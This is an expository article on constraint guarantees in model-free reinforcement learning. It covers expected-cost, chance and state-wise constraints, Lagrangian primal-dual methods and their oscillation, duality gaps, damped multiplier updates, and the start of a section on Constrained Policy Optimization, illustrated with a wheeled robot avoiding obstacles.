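# Constraint guarantees in model-free reinforcement learning

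## Constraints, costs and what a safety guarantee states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the program should earn as much reward as it can while keeping some unwanted quantity, such as collisions, energy use or drug dosage, below a set limit. Much of this work is intended for robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and much of it is called safe reinforcement learning. Despite the name, only some methods come with a theorem about the controller that training produces. Many have none, and the existing theorems differ a good deal in what they establish. Comparing them requires a precise definition of a constraint and of what it means to guarantee one.

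### A robot among obstacles

As an example, a small wheeled robot has to reach a series of goal points on a floor with obstacles. Its *state* at each time step consists of its position, its speed and the distances its sensors measure. It then takes an *action*, here a pair of wheel speeds. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines the action from the state. An *episode* is one full run of the task, which here lasts 1,000 steps, from step 0 to step T = 999.

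The designer supplies two signals, a reward and a cost. The reward is positive whenever the robot gets closer to its goal. The cost is 1 at every step in which the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise, so the total cost of an episode is the number of steps spent in contact.

Where the robot ends up after an action depends on wheel slip, motor delay and obstacles that shift when bumped. The *transition probabilities* describe these effects by giving the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. A model-based method estimates these probabilities and plans with the estimate. A *model-free* method runs the policy, records the states, rewards and costs that follow, and adjusts the policy directly from that record, without using the transition probabilities. This approach scales well to complicated systems, but Liu, Halev and Liu (2021) state in *Policy Learning with Constraints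 in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* that a model-free agent will inevitably violate its constraints while it learns, because it has no prior knowledge of the environment and must learn by trial and error.

Most algorithms also *discount* future rewards, multiplying a reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a reward at the end of the robot's episode for about 0.004%. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) explains that discounting is equivalent to leaving rewards undiscounted and ending the episode at a random time. With γ = 0.99, the robot would then run for about 100 steps on average. Discounting is a harmless convenience for rewards, but it matters for collisions, as explained below.

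### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such a task: states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost c and a cost limit d. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

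Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the sums run over the whole episode. E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce in the true environment. A task with several costs has one such inequality for each. A policy that satisfies them all is *feasible*.

This formulation is popular largely because it is convenient. As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the cost sum has the same form as the reward sum, so the methods that estimate and improve one also work for the other. But the E in the constraint means that only the average cost over episodes is limited, so a single episode can exceed the limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, cite Eitan Altman's 1999 result that a CMDP with finitely many states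 and actions has an optimal policy that does not change over time, but that this policy may have to choose its actions at random. Suppose the robot starts at a fork, with a fast route that costs 50 and a slow one that costs nothing, and the limit is 25. The best feasible policy takes the fast route half the time. Its average cost meets the limit, but half of its episodes cost twice the limit.

### Three kinds of constraint

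Wachi and colleagues count seven formulations in the literature. For most purposes three types are enough.

An *expected-cost constraint* is the one in the CMDP above, a limit on the average cumulative cost over episodes. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode contains any violation at all. If S is the set of states in which the robot touches nothing, the requirement is

P( sₜ is in S for every t from 0 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ,

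where δ is the tolerated share of bad episodes. A *state-wise constraint* must hold at every time step, with certainty or with a stated probability. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a torque limit on a robot arm, where one excess can ruin the hardware, and that of a drone confined to a band of altitudes. Under a constraint of this type, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) notes, a low cost at one step cannot make up for an excess at another.

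A guarantee that holds "with a stated probability" can apply to the whole trajectory or to each step separately. Paternain and colleagues require the whole trajectory to stay in the safe set with high probability, which they note is stricter than the per-step requirement. If the robot avoids contact with probability 99.9% at each step, and contacts at different steps are independent, only about 37% of its 1,000-step episodes will be free of contact.

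Two policies show how much the types can differ, assuming no discounting and a limit of 25. The *grazing* policy touches obstacles for 25 steps in every episode. The *jamming* policy touches no obstacles in 90% of episodes and wedges the robot against one for 250 steps in the other 10%. Both have an expected cost of 25.

| Requirement | Grazing policy | Jamming policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | met (25) | met (25) |
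| Contact in at most 10% of episodes | broken (100%) | met (10%) |
| Total cost at most 25 in every single episode | met | broken (250 in one episode in ten) |
| No contact at any step | broken | broken |

The expected-cost constraint does not distinguish the two policies. Some other constraints do, but which policy ranks as better depends on the constraint. (Wachi and colleagues show that a cap on every single episode becomes a state-wise constraint if one tracks the unspent budget and forbids any step that would overspend it.) The right type of constraint depends on the harm. If brief contact scuffs the paint, the grazing policy is a nuisance and the jamming policy burns out motors; if any contact injures a bystander, the grazing policy is far worse. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) argues against cumulative constraints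 for cases like the second, because a policy can satisfy them with a violation in every trajectory, so long as the total stays under the threshold.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured the full distribution of episode cost on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. On a goal-reaching task, policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method, had a mean cost of 19, which is within the limit, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. These figures are rough because they come from only three training runs, each with 100 test episodes, but the pattern is plainly closer to jamming than to grazing.

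### From expected cost to probability

The two kinds of constraint are nevertheless connected, and the connection takes three lines to prove. Let pₜ be the probability that the robot is touching an obstacle at step t. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound, or Boole's inequality). Hence

P( any contact in the episode ) ≤ p₀ + p₁ + … + p_T = E[ number of steps in contact ].

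If the average of the pₜ over the episode is at most δ/(T+1), their sum is at most δ, and the episode is free of violations with probability at least 1 − δ, whether or not the contacts are independent. Paternain and colleagues proved the conversion in this form, and Chen and colleagues build on it. The conversion lets ordinary CMDP algorithms handle a chance constraint, at least in principle, because the expected number of bad steps is a cumulative cost.

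If δ = 0.001, or one bad episode in a thousand, and episodes last 1,000 steps, the per-step budget is 0.001/1,000, or one in a million, and the expected cost per episode must not exceed 0.001. Tetteh and Fleming's experiments also use 1,000-step episodes, but their limit of 25 is 25,000 times as large. With that limit, the inequality gives a violation probability of "at most 25", which is uninformative. The grazing policy shows that a limit of 25 cannot guarantee any useful bound on this probability.

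The converse fails because the sum counts every step of contact, while the chance constraint counts each episode with contact only once. A robot that drives perfectly in 999 of 1,000 episodes and is stuck against an obstacle for all 1,000 steps of the other meets the chance constraint with δ = 0.001. Its expected cost, however, is 1, a thousand times the budget that the conversion allows. In general, a chance constraint guarantees only that the expected cost is at most δ(T+1). The expected cost equals the probability of a violation when an episode can contain at most one violation, for instance because it ends at the first collision.

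The conversion therefore rules out some acceptable policies. Chen and colleagues show that the resulting loss of reward is at most λδT/(T+1), where λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the penalty that the optimisation puts on a unit of constraint violation. This bound assumes that the network can represent any policy. They also derive a gradient for training on the chance constraint directly, but in practice the signal may be too sparse. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) report that the all-or-nothing version tended to stall learning on their humanoid and drone tasks, and they trained on a cumulative cost instead.

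Discounting can undo the conversion. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the discounted cost meets the corresponding budget, the violation probability is at most δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the steps of the episode. Without discounting, κ is 1. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, it is about 2,300, so for δ = 0.001 the upper bound on the probability of a collision is 2.3, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. A collision near the end of the episode has a weight of only about 0.00004 in the discounted sum, so many such collisions can occur before the cost exceeds the budget. Mestres and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee by dividing the per-step budget by κ, but that reduces a budget of one in a million to roughly one in two billion.

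### Four questions for any guarantee

A guarantee that a method satisfies a constraint can be checked only if it states which quantity it bounds, for which policies, with what certainty, and under which assumptions.

The *quantity* may be an expected cost, a violation probability or a cost at each step, and its definition includes the discount factor. Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they test learn from discounted costs but are evaluated on undiscounted totals, so a theorem about the discounted costs does not automatically apply to those totals. The bound may also exceed the limit. The main safety result of Mestres and colleagues allows a run that starts from a safe policy to exceed the limit by an amount made up of estimator bias (the error that remains however many samples are averaged) and a sampling error that shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. To keep to a limit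 of 25 under such a theorem, the designer has to train against a lower one.

A guarantee also depends on which policies it covers. Training produces a long sequence of policies, the *iterates*, and normally only the last goes into the robot. Many theorems instead concern an average over the iterates, which can mislead. Suppose that the limit is again 25 and the iterates alternate between expected costs of 50 and 0. The excesses of +25 and −25 cancel, so a theorem that bounds the sum of violations holds even though the robot breaks the limit in every second episode. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this error cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, and they sum only the positive excesses instead. The *mixture policy*, which draws one of the stored iterates at random, would satisfy the constraint in this example, but the last iterate might have an expected cost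 of 50. A guarantee for every iterate is stronger still, and anyone who trains on a physical machine needs one, because later safe episodes do not repair the damage from a crash.

Wachi and colleagues tabulate several dozen algorithms and mark whether each has a theoretical safety guarantee during training, after convergence, or both. They mark neither guarantee for Constrained Policy Optimization or for PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training.

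*Certainty* is the easiest part to misread, because it involves two different probabilities. The δ of the chance constraint applies to the episodes that a fixed policy will produce. The other probability applies to the learning process, which depends on random data and can be unlucky. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with high probability every policy their algorithm runs during learning is safe, where "safe" means that the expected cost stays within its limit. At the 99% level, such a guarantee can leave one learning process in a hundred with no bound, and it would still allow the jamming policy in the other ninety-nine. The confidence can also fall as training goes on. In the result of Mestres and colleagues, the allowed chance of failure adds up over updates, so an allowance of 0.001 per update reaches 1 after 1,000 updates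 and the guarantee is then empty. A smaller allowance fixes this with fairly few extra rollouts, since the number that the theorem requires grows only with the logarithm of the allowance's inverse.

The guarantees also depend on assumptions, some of which are unavoidable. Vignola and colleagues observe that safe exploration is ill-posed without prior knowledge, because no policy can be certified if the dynamics could be anything. Their method is model-based, and they assume a known prior model of the system with a known bound on its error. They also assume that at least one policy is safe, with a margin, under every dynamics the prior allows. For the robot, this means knowing in advance how much the simulator can differ from conditions on the floor, which is a lot to know. Other assumptions concern the algorithm, and the experimenter can check these. Mestres and colleagues report that their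 experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of rollouts and the step size, and that they have no tight figures for the bias of their estimates. The theorem therefore does not explain why the robots still performed well.

One assumption recurs so often that it has a name. The *Slater margin* is the amount by which some policy can satisfy the constraint with room to spare. For a single cost, a CMDP has a Slater margin of ξ > 0 if there is a policy π with

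C(π) ≤ d − ξ.

With several constraints, Müller and colleagues take the smallest margin that one such policy achieves across them. A robot that stands still in an empty spot has cost 0, so with a limit of 25 the margin is 25 and the assumption is easily met. The assumption becomes more restrictive as the limit tightens, because the cost is never negative and the margin therefore cannot exceed the limit d. For the budget of 0.001 from the conversion above, the margin is at most 0.001. If the limit is zero, there is no positive margin, and theorems that require one do not apply.

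The size of the margin also matters. In the setting of Müller and colleagues, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the optimal Lagrange multiplier is at most the episode length divided by the margin. For 1,000 steps, this ratio is 40 when the margin is 25 and a million when it is 0.001. Bounds that grow with this ratio are therefore weakest when limits are strict, as a safety engineer would want them to be.

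A low measured cost is only an average over the episodes that were run, so it settles none of the four questions. It does not bound the expected cost or the chance of a collision, and it does not apply to other policies produced by the same training procedure. By itself, it also does not include a probability of being wrong or the conditions under which future episodes would resemble those already run.

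## Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty for them from the reward. The designer picks a weight w, replaces the reward r at each step with r − w·c, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Most constrained methods in use refine this idea by changing the weight during training.

### A fixed penalty on cost

Suppose the robot from the earlier example has two policies. Policy A cuts between the obstacles and earns a reward of 10, with an expected 40 steps in contact. Policy B goes around them and earns 4, with an expected 10 steps in contact. The limit is 25, so A is infeasible and B stays well below it. The best feasible choice is to pick A or B by a fair coin toss before each episode, which gives an expected reward of 7 and exactly 25 expected steps in contact.

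Under the penalty, A scores 10 − 40w and B scores 4 − 10w. Training therefore produces A when w is below 0.2, which is 15 over the limit, and B when w is above 0.2, which gives up 3 of the 7 units of reward available within the limit. At exactly 0.2, A, B and every mixture of the two score 2, so training may produce any of them. A finer search over weights does not help. The penalised reward does not include the limit, so the tie stays at (10 − 4)/(40 − 10) = 0.2 even if the limit changes to 15 or 35, which would change how often the robot should take route A.

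The designer may not want a controller that picks a rough route at random. Suppose there is also a policy M that always takes a middle route, with reward 6.5 and cost 25. M is feasible and better than B, but no weight gives it the highest score. It comes closest at w = 0.2, where it scores 1.5, and at every other weight it falls further below the better of A and B.

Even a tolerable penalty weight is hard to find. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) found in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that simulated robots that earned high rewards needed a larger penalty before they met the constraint. They also point out that reward rises during training, so a weight that suits the end may be far too heavy at the start, when the policy may learn only to avoid cost. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) observe in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the right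 weight also depends on the transition probabilities. A model-free method does not have these probabilities.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The usual remedy is to let the algorithm adjust the weight itself. The *Lagrangian* combines the two goals in one expression,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),  with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of a unit of cost. For a fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so finding the policy that maximises L is the penalty method with w = λ. For a fixed policy, consider the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy is feasible, this λ is 0 and L equals the reward. If the policy breaks the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. Choosing the policy first, against the worst λ, is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

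Algorithms work in the opposite order. They define the *dual function* D(λ) as the largest value of L that any policy reaches at that λ, and look for the λ that makes D smallest. In the example, A gives 10 − 15λ and B gives 4 + 15λ, so

D(λ) = max(10 − 15λ, 4 + 15λ),

which has its minimum at λ = 0.2, where D = 7. That is also the reward of the best feasible mixture.

A *primal-dual* algorithm alternates two updates. It improves the policy for the reward r − λₖc, and then it moves the multiplier:

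λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(C(πₖ) − d)).

Here η is the step size. If πₖ maximises the Lagrangian, the slope of D at λₖ is −(C(πₖ) − d), so the multiplier update is gradient descent on D. The update needs only the measured cost of the current policy, so it suits model-free learning.

The two-policy example runs as follows when λ starts at 0, η = 0.01, and the policy step always finds the best response.

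| Round | λ | Best response | Cost | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | A | 40 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | A | 40 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | B | 10 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 0.15 | A | 40 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | B | 10 | 28.0 |
| 6 | 0.15 | A | 40 | 30.0 |

The pattern then repeats forever. The average cost approaches 25, but every second policy exceeds the limit by 15. With a step size of 0.001, the multiplier eventually alternates between 0.195 and 0.21, much closer to 0.2, but the best response still alternates between A and B. The smaller step also delays the first correction, since the first 14 policies are A.

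### PPO-Lagrangian

The common deep-learning version of this loop uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improves a neural-network policy in small steps and removes the incentive to move far from the policy that collected the data. In each round, PPO-Lagrangian runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and raises or lowers λ according to their average cost. One critic estimates future reward, another estimates future cost, and PPO takes a few gradient steps on the first estimate minus λ times the second. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) describes learning the cost weight alongside the policy as the most common approach to such problems. The loop is also used outside robotics. *Design Optimization of Nuclear Fusion Reactor through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to keep reactor designs within operational constraints,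 and updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy.

This departs from the textbook loop in several ways. A batch average stands in for C(π), the critics have errors of their own, and the policy only moves some way towards the best response. One might hope that gradual movement would at least stop the alternation. Let p be the probability of taking route A, so that the reward is 4 + 6p and the cost is 10 + 30p. If p follows the gradient of the Lagrangian continuously and the multiplier integrates the excess cost at a rate α, then

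dp/dt = 6 − 30λ  and  dλ/dt = α(30p − 15).

Differentiating the left-hand equation and substituting the other gives d²p/dt² = −900α(p − ½), which is the equation of a frictionless spring. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, p and λ circle the solution (½, 0.2) without settling on it, so a smooth oscillation replaces the jumps between A and B.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows the same behaviour in a neural-network policy on a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training. The multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle because it keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit. It peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit, and its high value then pushes the cost well below the limit.

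### Zero duality gap

In the example, the smallest value of D equals the best feasible reward, 7. In general optimisation problems the two can differ, and the difference is called the *duality gap*. If the gap is positive, even a perfect search over multipliers ends at the wrong value. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero in reinforcement learning if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraints with a Slater margin. This holds even though expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems can have a gap.

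Their proof replaces the policy with its *occupation measure* ρ(s, a), the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. Expected reward is then a weighted sum,

R(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a),

with an integral in place of the sum when states are continuous, and expected cost has the same form. Both are linear in ρ. An average of two occupation measures is again the occupation measure of some policy, so if two pairs of cost and reward are attainable, every pair on the straight line between them is attainable too. It follows that the best reward, plotted against the limit, is a concave curve. A straight line can then touch the curve from above at the actual limit, and this closes the gap. The slope of the line is the optimal multiplier. In the example the curve rises from 4 at a limit of 10 to 10 at a limit of 40, with a slope of 6/30 = 0.2.

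The same picture shows why the theorem does not guarantee a feasible policy. The line with slope 0.2 touches the curve at every point from B to A, not only at the cost limit of 25. A, B and all their mixtures therefore maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, with costs ranging from 10 to 40. The theorem equates only the optimal values of the primal and dual problems. A designer who solves the dual problem exactly learns that the optimal multiplier is 0.2 and that a reward of 7 is attainable within the limit, but may still end up with policy A, whose cost of 40 exceeds it.

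Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but that the converse can fail. They expect such failures to be widespread, and their reason is convincing. Maximising the Lagrangian is an unconstrained problem, so it always has a deterministic solution, whereas the optimal policies of a constrained problem are often all randomised. When they are, the Lagrangian must have at least two maximisers, one randomised and one deterministic.

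Paternain and colleagues also analyse a primal-dual algorithm and claim in their introduction that such methods converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. Their convergence theorem bounds D(λ) after a given number of multiplier updates, but not the cost. In the example with η = 0.001, D stays within about 2% of the optimum, alternating between 7.075 and 7.15, while the cost alternates between 40 and 10. The theorem also assumes that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed error of the best attainable Lagrangian at every multiplier, which nobody can check for a large neural network.

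Their experiment was an easier case than the example. An agent on a grid had to reach its goal over one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe one with 99% probability. When the policy step was exact, the gap effectively vanished. With a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only to a neighbourhood of zero. In both cases the agent learned to use the safe bridge. A 1% allowance leaves little room for mixing, so a policy that always takes the safe bridge is nearly optimal, and the problem of ties has almost no effect.

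The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the loss from using it is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ = 0.99. But as Paternain and colleagues concede, the networks in common use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a policy can't choose left or right with equal probability at a fork, because a bell curve centred between the two routes would steer the robot toward whatever is between them.

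The theorem also does not cover constraints that must hold for the worst transition probabilities in a given range, or chance constraints. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies the first kind, which might be required of a policy trained in simulation. It gives a small example with a positive duality gap, and the gap disappears when the range contains only one value. For a chance constraint, Chen and colleagues show that the gap is at most λδT/(T+1), the same bound as for the reward lost by converting to expected cost, but they do not show that the gap is zero.

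### Convergence of averages and of the last iterate

The average behaves well for a simple reason. Each multiplier update adds at least η times the excess cost of the current policy, so over K rounds

Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ₀)/η.

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess shrinks in proportion to 1/K. In the run tabulated above, λ never exceeds 0.30, so the average excess after K policies is at most 30/K, or 0.03 after 1,000 policies. This bound applies only to the average, not to the excess of any one policy.

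The obvious use of this result is to deploy the mixture policy. It meets an expected-cost constraint in the limit, but half of the robot's episodes would still cost 40. The mixture also requires storing every network. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the average must be over policies, not their parameters, and a compact network that reproduces it is hard to find. Averaging the weights of networks A and B generally gives a third policy whose cost could be anything.

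Tessler and colleagues sought a guarantee for the last iterate itself. Their algorithm, RCPO, updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all. The proof relies on the multiplier changing slowly enough that the policy update can treat it as constant. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the conditions for a closely related proof: bounded rewards and constraint values, a bound on episode length, at least one policy that satisfies the constraint, and step sizes that follow the standard schedules for three-speed methods. Under these conditions, its algorithm converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. According to the paper, the conditions "may be strict and ideal" and the practical algorithm needs simplifications. Implementations often use constant step sizes, which the schedules do not allow.

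Even with the right schedules, two difficulties remain for these proofs. Gradient steps find local optima, and if the expected cost has a local minimum above the limit, the policy can stay there while λ grows indefinitely. The usual argument also requires the policy reached by the fast updates to change continuously with λ. In the two-policy example, that policy jumps from A to B at λ = 0.2, the value that λ approaches. Stooke and colleagues cite RCPO and the duality paper as having shown convergence to optimal, constraint-satisfying policies, whereas Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that dual methods do not converge to such policies in general. Convergence can safely be claimed where the Lagrangian has a single maximiser at the optimal multiplier.

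Regularisation creates a single maximiser artificially. It replaces the Lagrangian with

L(π, λ) + τ( H(π) + λ²/2 ),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and τ is a small positive number. The entropy term rewards the policy for mixing, and the quadratic term keeps the multiplier from growing. If the entropy in the example applies only to the choice between A and B, the best response at λ is to take route A with probability

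p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6 − 30λ)/τ)),

which changes smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as λ passes 0.2. With τ = 1 and η = 0.001, the multiplier settles at about 0.199 and the cost at about 25.2. The remaining excess of 0.2 is the price of regularisation, since the regularised problem has its solution where C(π) − d = τλ. A designer can remove it by training against a slightly lower limit. The step size must also be small relative to τ. With η = 0.01 the example still oscillates, between costs of roughly 17 and 33.

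Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proved that the last iterate converges for a scheme of this kind. They also give an "optimistic" method, which extrapolates from recent gradients instead of regularising. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Their analysis of the regularised scheme covers a single constraint, and Müller and colleagues extended it to any number. With suitable settings, every constraint violation and the loss of reward are at most ε once the number of steps exceeds a constant times ε⁻¹⁰. Halving ε therefore multiplies this number of steps by 1,024. The constant grows as the Slater margin shrinks.

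These theorems are the closest multiplier methods come to a guarantee for the policy deployed on the robot. However, they assume that the algorithm knows the true expected reward and cost of its current policy at each step, for instance by computing them from known transition probabilities. A model-free learner can only estimate these values, so learning from samples needs a separate analysis.

Simulations by Müller and colleagues suggest that the oscillation does occur and that regularisation stops it. They generated random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, and made reward and constraint conflict because the constraint was otherwise too easy to satisfy. The unregularised algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. A larger learning rate made it oscillate faster, but no rate reduced the size of the swings. The regularised version stopped oscillating,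 although with settings tuned by hand. The settings from the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

### Multipliers as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues go further and conclude from the problem of ties that some tasks cannot be solved with any fixed weighting of rewards. Their example is an agent that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, and has a base, R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

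Suppose each visit to the base earns a reward of 1, and visits to the regions R₁ and R₂ earn λ₁ and λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the regions. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays in R₁ forever and never visits R₂. Likewise, if λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it never visits R₁. Only λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 avoids these outcomes, but then every visit earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal and the weighted reward gives no basis for choosing among them.

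Their remedy is to make the multiplier an input of the policy, alongside the state, instead of looking for a single best multiplier. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and learns a good response to each, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The multiplier update runs only after deployment, when the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, compares its results with the requirement, adjusts λ, and continues with the response to the new value. The multiplier therefore records the accumulated shortfall. When the agent has visited R₁ too few times, λ₁ rises above 1 and the agent goes there.

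For this procedure, they prove that the long-run average along the agent's own trajectory meets every requirement with probability one, and that the expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds the gap between any single reward and its target. The proof assumes a Slater margin, bounded rewards, and unbiased estimates of each policy's long-run performance from the steps between updates. An appendix replaces the unbiasedness assumption with a condition on the number of steps. The proof also assumes that the network has learned a true best response for every λ, which neural network training can't ensure.

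In a simulation of the three-place problem, the agent switched between staying in R₁ and leaving it, and its average was the required third. An ordinary primal-dual method showed the same switching but reacted far more slowly. Its policy changed about 8,000 rollouts after λ₁ exceeded 1, because the network had to relearn its response each time. In a larger version with four regions, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met their requirements.

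This is a sound solution for constraints on long-run averages, such as energy use, wear or coverage of an area. The robot among obstacles, however, would follow A after a run of low-cost episodes and B after a run of high-cost ones, and half of its episodes would still have a cost of 40. The controller would also have to measure its cost during operation and carry λ over from one episode to the next, since resetting λ would erase the record of past costs.

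A running tally of the constraint in the state can also serve stricter purposes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts its own bounded penalty, which depends on such a tally, with an earlier design by Sootla and colleagues that sets the reward to minus infinity once the budget runs out. That design is meant to keep every run within the budget, and under it the robot could not follow route A to the end.

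### PID, augmented-Lagrangian and ADRC updates as damping

Other methods keep the ordinary loop and try to damp its oscillation. Stooke and colleagues observed that the standard multiplier update is what control engineers call *integral control*: λ is proportional to the accumulated excess cost. Industrial controllers usually add a *proportional* term, which responds to the present error, and a *derivative* term, which responds to its rate of change. The resulting PID update is

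λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·∫e + K_D·de/dt),  with e = C(π) − d,

where the three constants K are gains that the designer has to set. In the spring equation for the two-policy example, a proportional term of strength β adds friction:

d²p/dt² = −900α(p − ½) − 900β·dp/dt.

The oscillation now dies away, and the policy settles at p = ½ with a cost of 25. The derivative term responds to the trend in the cost before the cost reaches the limit, but Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may be prone to instability.

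Their analysis is more general than this example but makes the same idealised assumptions of continuous time, exact gradients and an equality constraint. Under these assumptions, the proportional term can only add damping, and an older convergence result applies if the damping is positive in every direction. They leave a more rigorous analysis to future work, and theirs does not bound the cost of a policy that PPO produces from noisy batches. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also describe the PID update as lacking theoretical guarantees, and add that in practice it often does no better than the plain update.

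The augmented Lagrangian puts the damping into the policy's objective. While λ + ρ(C(π) − d) is positive, the objective is

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) − (ρ/2)(C(π) − d)²,

and the multiplier update uses ρ as its step size. Each gradient step then works as if the multiplier were λ + ρ(C(π) − d), so an excess raises the price immediately, much as a proportional term does. The squared term also breaks the tie. With ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0, the best response in the example is a mixture with a cost of 27. The update then gives λ = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the next best response has a cost of exactly 25.

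Zhang, Yang and colleagues apply this idea to state-wise constraints, using a neural network to supply a separate multiplier for each state. They prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any limit point of the policies is feasible and optimal. This is the strongest theorem about any of the damped methods, but it also needs strong assumptions. The networks must represent their targets exactly, every policy update must find the exact optimum, and the return must be concave and the constraint function convex in the policy. The duality theorem handles the lack of concavity by using occupation measures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues say that this approach is difficult to extend to infinitely many state-wise constraints, so they assume concavity instead.

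The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists, which is doubtful for the implemented version. That version limits the expected discounted cost from each state to zero, so no policy can satisfy the constraint with slack, as Slater's condition requires. An exact update could also raise a multiplier but never lower it.

Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC), another technique from control engineering, is the basis of the update in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. It makes two changes to PID. An observer estimates how noise and policy changes are disturbing the cost, and the multiplier compensates for the estimate. The update also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. From a cost of 40 that is initially steady, with a limit of 25 and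 a tightening speed c, the target after time t is

25 + 15(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

or still about 36 when ct = 1. Early violations are thus part of the design.

The theorem for this method shows that, above a certain observer gain, the error in estimating the disturbance is smaller than under integral control at every frequency. With a further condition on the gain, the lag is smaller too. The theorem assumes that the cost behaves as a second-order system whose disturbances have bounded size and sensitivity. The required gain depends on those bounds, which are not known for a neural network in training. The paper reports up to 74% fewer violations on its benchmarks. However, the theorem concerns how quickly and accurately the multiplier responds, and a faster response can still leave the last policy above the limit.

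## Trust-region updates and the bound behind Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit, so some policies break the constraint during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead tries to predict the next policy's cost and rejects updates that would exceed the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the first general-purpose method with "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". CPO still uses a multiplier but computes it from scratch at every update, so past values don't make it lag. Predicting the cost is difficult because the algorithm has episodes only from the current policy, while the constraint applies to the next one, which has never run.

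### The cost advantage and the surrogate cost

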